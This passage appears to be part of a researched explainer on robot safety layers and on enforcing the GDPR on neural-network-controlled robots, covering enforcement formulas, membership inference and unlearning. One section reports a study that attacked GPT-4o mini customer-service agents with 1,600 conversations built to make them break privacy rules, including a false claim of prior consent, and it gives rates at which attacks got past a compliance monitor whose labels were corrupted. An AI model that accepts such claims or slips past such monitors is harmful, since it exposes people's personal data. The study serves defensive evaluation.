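Kwon and colleagues tested the layer in simulations where gravity, mass, friction and two other properties had values outside the training range. Combined with safer training, the layer kept violations low while the robots did their tasks well. Rival methods tended to achieve only one of the two. The runs took 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute.

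The proof guarantees much less than these results might suggest. It limits the share of time steps with a violation to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is 2 per cent here and ε depends on how often the robot has no safe action. Even if a safe action is always available, a controller that runs 100 times a second could average two violating steps per second. If ε is 10 per cent, the limit rises to 11.8 per cent. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence and recommend the shield as one layer among several.

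Cirrincione and Fagiolini's filter adapts differently, by learning together with the controller. On a simulated seven-jointed arm, the filter and controller trained smoothly from scratch, and the filter intervened in 36 per cent of steps. When they resumed training from an earlier version with the same reward, the filter intervened in 71 per cent of steps, because it had adapted to the old controller and resisted departures from its behaviour. They therefore advise retraining the filter from scratch whenever the task or the reward changes. A hospital that taught its robot to open doors, for example, would also have to retrain the filter. Their statistical guarantee for the learned function becomes meaningless above ten state variables, and this arm has 35.

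Adaptive layers seem most useful for avoiding unnecessary stops and clumsy movements when conditions change. They are a poor replacement for a fixed stop, because the part that manufacturers most need to keep constant would then depend on learned estimates.

### Does tracing decisions make limits enforceable?

To address drift, An proposes the monitoring and auditing described at the start, which depend on explainability. An argues that if people can trace why the robot made each decision, they can set transparent, enforceable boundaries.

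The two-neuron controller is a fair test of whether tracing is enough to enforce a rule, because anyone can trace it completely. After 49 quick deliveries, an engineer can attribute the speed of 0.925 metres per second to w, and the value of w to 49 rewards, and so knows exactly which change to undo. But the robot has been breaking its speed limit since the first delivery, and being able to trace the cause did not prevent this. A limiter that caps every command at 0.8 metres per second would have enforced the rule from the start, even on a network that nobody understands.

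An's proposal does address a weakness of the limiter, which hides the drift while w continues to rise. After 200 deliveries the network is commanding 1.35 metres per second, so a failure of the limiter would be far more dangerous than on the first day. Monitoring would reveal this, and in this case counting how often the limiter intervenes would be enough, without explaining the network's decisions.

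In larger networks, people also make mistakes when they have explanations to work from. In Kaczmarek's experiment, participants given the best kind of explanation still misdiagnosed about one fault in nine. That is a real improvement over having no explanation, and it would help an engineer decide whether to restore earlier weights. But a person working from explanations is too unreliable, and much too slow, to decide whether an arm should stop in the next two milliseconds.

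## Can privacy law be enforced on a robot run by a neural network?

A hospital delivery robot can follow a rule to stay half a metre from every patient and still film them all. Privacy law limits what the robot's operator does with the pictures and sound it collects. Ordinary software can block or delete the data that the robot handles as files, but some data may remain in the network's weights, where it is much harder to delete.

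### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the hospital. The law calls this organisation a "controller", but it is called the operator below to avoid confusion with a robot controller. "Processing" includes collecting and deleting data, so the law covers even a video frame that the robot discards after a few milliseconds if someone in it is identifiable.

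Five duties matter most for a robot with cameras and microphones.

The operator needs a lawful basis for processing personal data. Consent is one, but a robot in a corridor can't stop every visitor to ask for it. A private hospital would more likely rely on its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities, sets out the three-step test for this basis in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The hospital must have a real and lawful interest, such as delivering medicine. It must need the data for that interest and have no less intrusive way of pursuing it, so a camera is hard to justify if a laser scanner would do the same job. Finally, the interests of the people filmed must not outweigh the hospital's. Footage that reveals someone's health needs a further justification.

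If the hospital collects footage to avoid collisions, purpose limitation bars it from using that footage for an incompatible purpose, such as timing how fast the nurses walk. Data minimisation restricts the hospital to the data its purpose requires. The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent under which it was processed. Article 25 requires data protection by design, meaning that the hospital, as operator, must build suitable safeguards into the system from the planning stage, taking account of cost, risk and the state of the art. The GDPR only encourages the robot's manufacturer to help with this.

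China's proposed ethics standard for humanoid robots also has privacy clauses, but the GDPR already applies, and researchers have tried to turn its rules into code.

### A reform still under negotiation

None of these duties had changed by early December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

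Two of the proposals would affect robots. One concerns the lawful basis for using personal data in AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the campaign group noyb reads the new article as a presumption that companies training or using AI have an overriding legitimate interest. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the same change more mildly, as a clarification with safeguards. noyb opposes the reform, so its reading is probably the least favourable available, but its objection that the article favours a technology over a purpose is serious. On that reading, a hospital could more easily justify filming patients if a neural network processed the pictures than if a hand-written program used them for the same task.

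The other proposal concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a new Article 25a would confirm that data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. A hospital might replace patients' names with numbers and send the robot's footage to the manufacturer for retraining. The manufacturer would then hold personal data only if it could recognise people from their faces, voices or the way they walk.

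noyb calls this a narrowing of the definition of personal data, while the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the definition stays as it is. Both descriptions can be fair, since the wording of the definition would survive and the new article would affect whose data it catches.

### Events that software can observe, block or cause

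Runtime enforcement is the privacy counterpart of a safety layer. A program called an enforcer watches events as they happen and steps in when one would break a written policy. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, sort events by what the enforcer can do about them. It can observe some events, block others before they happen, and cause others to happen. On the hospital robot, the sorting might look like this:

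| Event | Observe | Block | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor walks into view | Only if a detector notices | No | No |
| Someone says "delete that" | Only if the robot understands speech | No | No |
| The robot saves a clip | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| The robot uploads a clip | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| The robot deletes a clip | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The engineer has to build the system so that these entries are true. The enforcer can block saving only if the recording software requests its approval first, and it can cause deletion only if it has a command for doing so.

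The policy itself is a formula in temporal logic, the language used earlier for rules about the order of events. A rule that the robot may use a clip of someone only after that person has consented could read

ALWAYS, for every clip, person and purpose: uses(clip, person, purpose) IMPLIES ONCE consent(person, purpose)

ONCE means "now or at some earlier time". The enforcer can guarantee this rule by blocking every use of a clip that has no matching consent in the log. It could also guarantee the rule by blocking all uses of clips, even those with consent. Hublet and colleagues therefore look for "transparently" enforceable policies, which an enforcer can uphold while intervening only when it has to.

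They use a formula of this kind as a simple illustration, and a hospital would need more. If Ana consents on Monday and withdraws her consent on Wednesday, ONCE is still true on Thursday, so the enforcer would let the robot go on using her clips. The GDPR allows people to withdraw consent at any time. The right-hand side should therefore be

(NOT withdraws(person, purpose)) SINCE consent(person, purpose)

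This is true only if the person has consented and has not withdrawn since.

### Erasing a clip within 30 days

A rule about deletion looks forward in time:

ALWAYS, for every person and clip: request(person, clip) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] erase(clip)

The brackets set the time limit. Without one, the rule would be useless to an enforcer, because the robot could keep postponing the deletion without ever breaking the rule. With the limit, the enforcer works through a log as follows.

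| Day | Event | Deadlines still open | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robot saves clip 1 (Ana) and clip 2 (Ben) | None | Nothing |
| 3 | Ana asks for clip 1 to go | Clip 1: day 33 | Notes the deadline |
| 5 | Ben asks for clip 2 to go | Clip 1: day 33; clip 2: day 35 | Notes the deadline |
| 12 | Staff delete clip 2 | Clip 1: day 33 | Drops Ben's deadline |
| 33 | Clip 1 is still there | Clip 1: today | Orders the deletion |

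Nothing happens on day 33 to prompt the enforcer, so it needs a clock and the ability to act without a triggering event, which Hublet and colleagues include in their design. The robot must also be switched on. A delivery robot with a flat battery from day 30 to day 40 would miss the deadline even if its enforcer were correct.

The formula also only approximates the law. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay". The one-month limit in recital 59, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, is the deadline for responding to the request. A robot that always waited until the thirtieth day would obey the formula but probably break the law. Thirty days can also be longer than the one-month limit, since a month from 31 January ends in February. Deleting a file takes almost no effort, so an engineer would do better to write one day into the formula and leave the rest of the month for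 requests that need a human decision.

Some erasure decisions need a person, because the right to erasure has exceptions, for example when the operator needs the data for a legal claim. If a patient trips over the robot, the operator may have to keep the clip that shows it. The engineer can add "AND NOT hold(clip)" to the left-hand side of the deletion rule, but a person has to decide when to place a hold. Holds can also be avoided by recording less. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty need not conflict with erasure if the log contains only distances and stops, with no images of people.

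The enforcer can delete only the copies it controls. If the robot uploaded Ana's clip to the manufacturer on day 1, deleting the robot's copy on day 33 doesn't remove the manufacturer's copy, and the hospital still has to get that one deleted.

### Translating the GDPR into formulas

Hublet and colleagues also worked with a real law, the GDPR. They took DAPRECO, an existing translation of most of the GDPR into logic, and converted its 966 formulas into temporal logic that an enforcement tool could process. They then corrected DAPRECO's versions of provisions in Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17.

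Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires an operator who relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. Hublet and colleagues found that the DAPRECO formula imposed this duty only if the consent and the processing happened at the same moment, so it did not cover a patient who consented at admission and was filmed the next morning. They put ONCE in front of the consent so that earlier consent counted, tidied up the definitions, and ran the result through a checking tool. The tool confirmed that an enforcer could enforce the rule transparently by blocking any processing for which the system can't demonstrate earlier consent.

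Lawyers had helped to validate the faulty formula. Hublet and colleagues blame undocumented terms and an overly complicated notation for time. They acknowledge that no lawyers were involved in their own version, so it may contain legal mistakes that a logician wouldn't see.

Their method suggests which articles software can enforce, because every term in a formula has to be an event that the system can report. They don't sort the articles this way themselves.

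| Provision | What an enforcer could do | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Art. 5 | Block a use whose purpose is not on the list | Whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one |
| Data minimisation, Art. 5 | Block types of data not listed for that purpose | Which types the purpose needs |
| Lawful basis, Art. 6 | Block use with no recorded basis | Whether the hospital's interest outweighs the patient's |
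| Consent, Art. 7 | Block use with no recorded consent | Whether the patient was free to refuse |
| Information, Arts. 12 and 13 | Play or display a notice before recording | Whether visitors can understand it |
| Erasure, Art. 17 | Delete by a deadline | Whether an exception applies |
| Data protection by design, Art. 25 | Very little | Which safeguards are suitable at what cost |

Koops and Leenes argued in 2014 that privacy regulation can't be hardcoded, and they were right about what the last column covers. What the middle column covers is still useful. A hospital that has decided what data its robot needs can make sure it collects nothing else, which many operators can't promise at present.

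To delete every clip of Ana, the robot has to identify which clips show her. The obvious method is face recognition, which involves more sensitive data than the clips themselves. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an operator doesn't have to collect extra data just to identify people for this purpose. If the hospital can't tell who is in its footage, Ana may have to tell it that she was in the east corridor at ten past two. An enforcer can then delete clips by place and time, which the robot records anyway.

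### What happens when the labels are wrong

The enforcer acts on labels such as "clip of Ana" or "purpose: maintenance". Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, measured what happens when some labels are wrong. They used four software agents that serve customers in writing, all running on the language model GPT-4o mini. The agents handled shop orders, airline bookings, medical records and bank checks.

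Their monitor labels each message and each action with the types of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. It then checks four rules:

- The person has consented to this purpose, unless another lawful basis covers it.
- The operator has declared the purpose in advance.
- The action uses only the data listed for its purpose.
- Nothing discloses a person's data after that person has asked for erasure.

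If a customer writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor ignores the claim, because only a separate opt-in system can record consent. A hospital robot would need the same protection against a visitor who tells it the patient doesn't mind being filmed.

Kahani and colleagues ran 1,600 conversations designed to make the agents break a rule. Without a monitor, some types of attack on some agents worked every time. A standard filter that looks for personal data in one message at a time stopped many attempts to collect too much, but missed nearly all the attacks that depended on earlier events, such as whether anyone had given consent. When every label was correct, the monitor stopped every violation and raised no false alarms in 400 harmless conversations. That is roughly what one would expect from the design, since a correct rule applied to correct labels can't go wrong.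 Kahani and colleagues describe the result as a check of the logic and say it doesn't guarantee the same performance in real use.

They then corrupted the labels in two separate tests, removing labels at random in one and adding labels that didn't belong in the other. The table gives the worst result for any agent and type of attack. The middle column counts only attacks that would have worked without the monitor.

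| Labels corrupted | Attacks that got through (labels missing) | False alarms (labels added) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

A real classifier makes both kinds of error at once, so an operator should expect some of each.

One type of attack, using data for an undeclared purpose, never succeeded at any error rate. The monitor took most of its information about purposes from a fixed list that ties each tool to a purpose, and missing data labels didn't affect that list. The same approach would suit a robot. If the upload function exists only for maintenance, the enforcer can read the purpose from a settings file instead of inferring it from the robot's behavior.

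Even with correct labels, people may disagree about what counts as a violation. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model only the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge a sample of violations. It agreed with their scoring in 88 per cent of cases overall, but in only 71 per cent of cases involving consent. Their rules are, as they say, one reasonable reading of the law, and a court could prefer another.

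The check takes about two millionths of a second per event, so it would fit easily into a robot's control loop. Recognising what is in a camera image takes far longer. It seems nobody has published a test of such a monitor on a physical robot. The figures above don't show how well it would work on one, because personal data is easier to find in text than in video.

### Bathrooms and children

Suppose a robot saves ten frames a second and must not save any in a bathroom. It spends a minute in one, and its classifier fails to recognise the room in 10 per cent of frames. If the errors are independent, the robot saves about 60 of the 600 frames. An engineer can prevent nearly all of these saves by making the enforcer block saving for two minutes after any frame that looks like a bathroom. The robot would then save three or more frames only if the classifier missed the first three in a row, which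 happens once in a thousand visits.

Camera errors are rarely independent, though. A classifier that fails on a dimly lit wet room will probably fail on every frame of it, in which case the delay doesn't help. At the same average error rate, the robot might avoid filming in nine bathrooms but film its entire visit to the tenth. Kahani and colleagues removed labels independently, so their 12 per cent could be too optimistic for a camera.

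One recommendation is for the monitor to block an action when it can't determine whether the action is allowed. On a robot, the harm from a wrong block depends on what the monitor blocks. If it wrongly refuses to save one corridor clip in six, the hospital loses some footage it could probably do without. If it wrongly switches off the camera, the robot may lose the sensor it uses to avoid people, which would create a safety hazard. The monitor should therefore block the saving or uploading of frames and leave the live image available to the safety layer.

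The robot's camera would still capture the bathroom, and under the GDPR that is still processing. The marked map described earlier avoids this. A radio tag beside each door also avoids it, by making the robot close a shutter over the camera before it enters and navigate by laser scanner. Tags can fail too, but they are easier to check than a classifier, because an inspector can test every tag in the building in an afternoon and nobody can test a classifier on every bathroom.

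Children are harder to mark on a map. The GDPR calls for special care with their data and gives their interests more weight in the balancing test for legitimate interests, but cameras can't reliably distinguish a tall 15-year-old from an 18-year-old. The engineer can avoid this problem by changing the rule so that the hospital handles everyone's footage as it would a child's. The robot then needs no child detector, though the hospital loses some footage of adults that it could lawfully have kept.

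### What the weights reveal

Deleting a clip doesn't remove its effect on a network that has already trained on it. Membership inference tests whether such an effect is detectable. An attacker with a piece of data and a trained network tries to work out whether the data was in the training set.

Suppose a company trained a vision-language-action model on recordings from people's kitchens, and an attacker has a recording of Ana's kitchen. The attacker feeds it to the network and compares the arm movements the network outputs with those in the recording. Networks usually fit their training examples better than new ones. If the average error is 0.02 for Ana's kitchen and about 0.08 for similar kitchens that can't have been in the training data, her recording was probably used in training. This would matter more if all the recordings came from a cancer clinic, because it would reveal that Ana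 was a patient.

Researchers usually measure the success of these attacks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether spiking networks protect privacy. Moshruba and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The attack's AUC was 0.82 against the conventional network and 0.59 against the spiking one, which suggests that spikes protect privacy. Guan and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as the spiking network runs for more time steps, and judged the two kinds of network about equally vulnerable overall.

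The results conflict less than they seem to. With four time steps, an output neuron that spikes at most once per step can express only five levels of confidence. A training picture with a true score of 0.97 and a new one with 0.91 both round to 1. With 25 steps there are 26 levels, and the scores become 0.96 and 0.92, a difference that an attacker can use. This probably helps explain Guan and colleagues' finding. If so, the protection comes from coarse outputs rather than from spikes themselves, and a developer who adds time steps to make a network more accurate also weakens that protection.

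An average such as AUC can also hide serious leaks. If an attack identifies 2 per cent of the training examples with certainty and has to guess about the rest, its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. That looks like almost perfect privacy, even though the people in that 2 per cent have none.

Both studies tested image classifiers, and a robot controller may leak more or less than a classifier does. Some controllers have no personal data to leak. The spiking networks on the flapping-wing robot learned from motion sensors, and the Astrobee network learned from simulated positions and speeds. The risk comes from controllers trained on images or sound from places where people live and work.

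### When is a trained model anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer would like to treat the finished weights as anonymous. In 2024 the Irish privacy authority asked the EDPB whether that is always allowed, and Opinion 28/2024 says it is not. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data, even by accident, by querying it. Authorities must judge each model separately and consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

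Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* interprets the first part of the test as covering membership inference. If so, an authority would want to see evidence like the studies of spiking networks. Those studies wouldn't settle whether the risk is "insignificant", because the opinion sets no numerical threshold for it. An AUC of 0.59 is much better for privacy than 0.82, but it is still above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

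If a hospital buys a robot whose trained model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects authorities to consider whether the hospital appropriately checked that the developer had trained the model lawfully. The hospital should ask where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the hospital's use of it. In either case, whatever the robot films in the hospital is personal data.

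A hospital is in a weaker position if its robot learns on the ward. It could show that the model was anonymous on delivery, but that assessment wouldn't cover weights that have since changed in response to patients. If those weights contain personal data, copying them also counts as processing that data. An inspector who takes a copy to check the robot, or a manufacturer who collects weights from a thousand robots to build a better model, would need a lawful basis.

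### Removing one person from a network

If Ana's data is in the weights and she has a right to erasure, the operator has to remove it. The certain way to do this is to retrain the network from scratch without her recordings. This is feasible for a controller as small as the Astrobee network, but it could be very expensive for a large vision-language-action model.

A developer can reduce the retraining by planning ahead. One method splits the recordings into, say, ten groups, trains a separate network on each and averages their outputs. To remove Ana's data, the developer retrains only the network that learned from her group, which takes about a tenth of the work of retraining all ten. But averaging is risky for a robot because the average of two safe routes may not be safe, as in the earlier example of the pillar.

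Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. The developer adjusts the trained weights until the network fits Ana's recordings no better than recordings it has never seen. The developer can check this with a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether her recordings were in the training data. A failed attack is weaker evidence that their influence is gone than retraining without them, because a better attack might succeed.

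Most unlearning methods assume that the developer has stored the training set and that the network has stopped learning. A spiking controller with frozen weights can meet both conditions, though its developer would have to use surrogate gradients again to adjust it. A controller with plasticity, which keeps learning as it runs, meets neither, and each person's effect on it gets mixed into what it learns afterwards. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.5, and each encounter with a person moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. Ana's visit raises it to 0.55, and Ben's then raises it to 0.595. Subtracting Ana's 0.05 leaves 0.545, but Ben's visit alone would have produced 0.55.

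To remove Ana's influence exactly, the robot would have to restore its weights from before she arrived and replay everything since without her. That requires a stored recording of Ben and everybody else, which data minimisation was supposed to prevent. Even then the replay would be imperfect, because Ana's visit may have changed where the robot went next and whom it met. The hospital could instead restore the old weights and accept the loss of everything learned since.

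Whichever method the hospital chooses, it ends up with new weights that need their own safety tests. If it has to remove someone's data from the network every week, it also has to repeat the tests weekly.

It is much easier to keep personal data out of the learning process. A robot can adapt to a worn wheel or a heavier load using wheel speeds and motor currents, without images of people. A designer can therefore freeze the part of the network that processes images and let only the part that receives joint and motor readings keep learning. An inspector can confirm this arrangement from the network's wiring, without interpreting its weights. The arrangement does not keep out personal data if the robot supports a patient's leg during physiotherapy, because its joint readings describe the patient.

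### The map of a home

A robot that works in a home usually stores a map of it. The map may reveal how many people sleep there, whether someone uses a wheelchair and, if the robot notes which rooms are occupied, when the house is empty. If the map can be linked to a household, it is personal data even though it contains no pictures.

The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes. It probably does not apply to a family whose robot stores its map on board and uses it only for cleaning, but it does apply to a manufacturer that receives a copy of the map. On-board storage is therefore a privacy advantage, and the low power use of neuromorphic chips could make it practical for more robots. It protects the map only while the robot stays in the house, so an owner who sells the robot needs a way to erase the map.

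How easily the owner can do that depends on the form of the map. A conventional map is a file that marks each cell of a grid as free or occupied, so the owner can delete all of it or blank out only the bedroom. A brain-inspired robot may instead learn its way around by changing the strengths of the connections in its network. Each place is then spread over many connections, which also help to represent other places. The owner can erase the whole map by resetting every connection to its factory value, but trying to remove only the bedroom could also damage the map of other rooms, which is the same problem as with removing only Ana.

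The owner also cannot rely on the memory fading over time. In a model by Brazzini and colleagues, a network whose analog weights drifted still classified many images correctly after 60 days. This kind of memory keeps its contents when the power is off, so a robot in a second-hand shop could still hold the layout of its previous owner's home.

Deleting the map can also harm privacy, because it may be the robot's only record of where the bathroom is. After a full reset, the robot has to explore the house again with its camera on. A designer could store the no-filming zones in a small separate file, which the owner could keep when deleting the rest of the map and delete before selling the robot.
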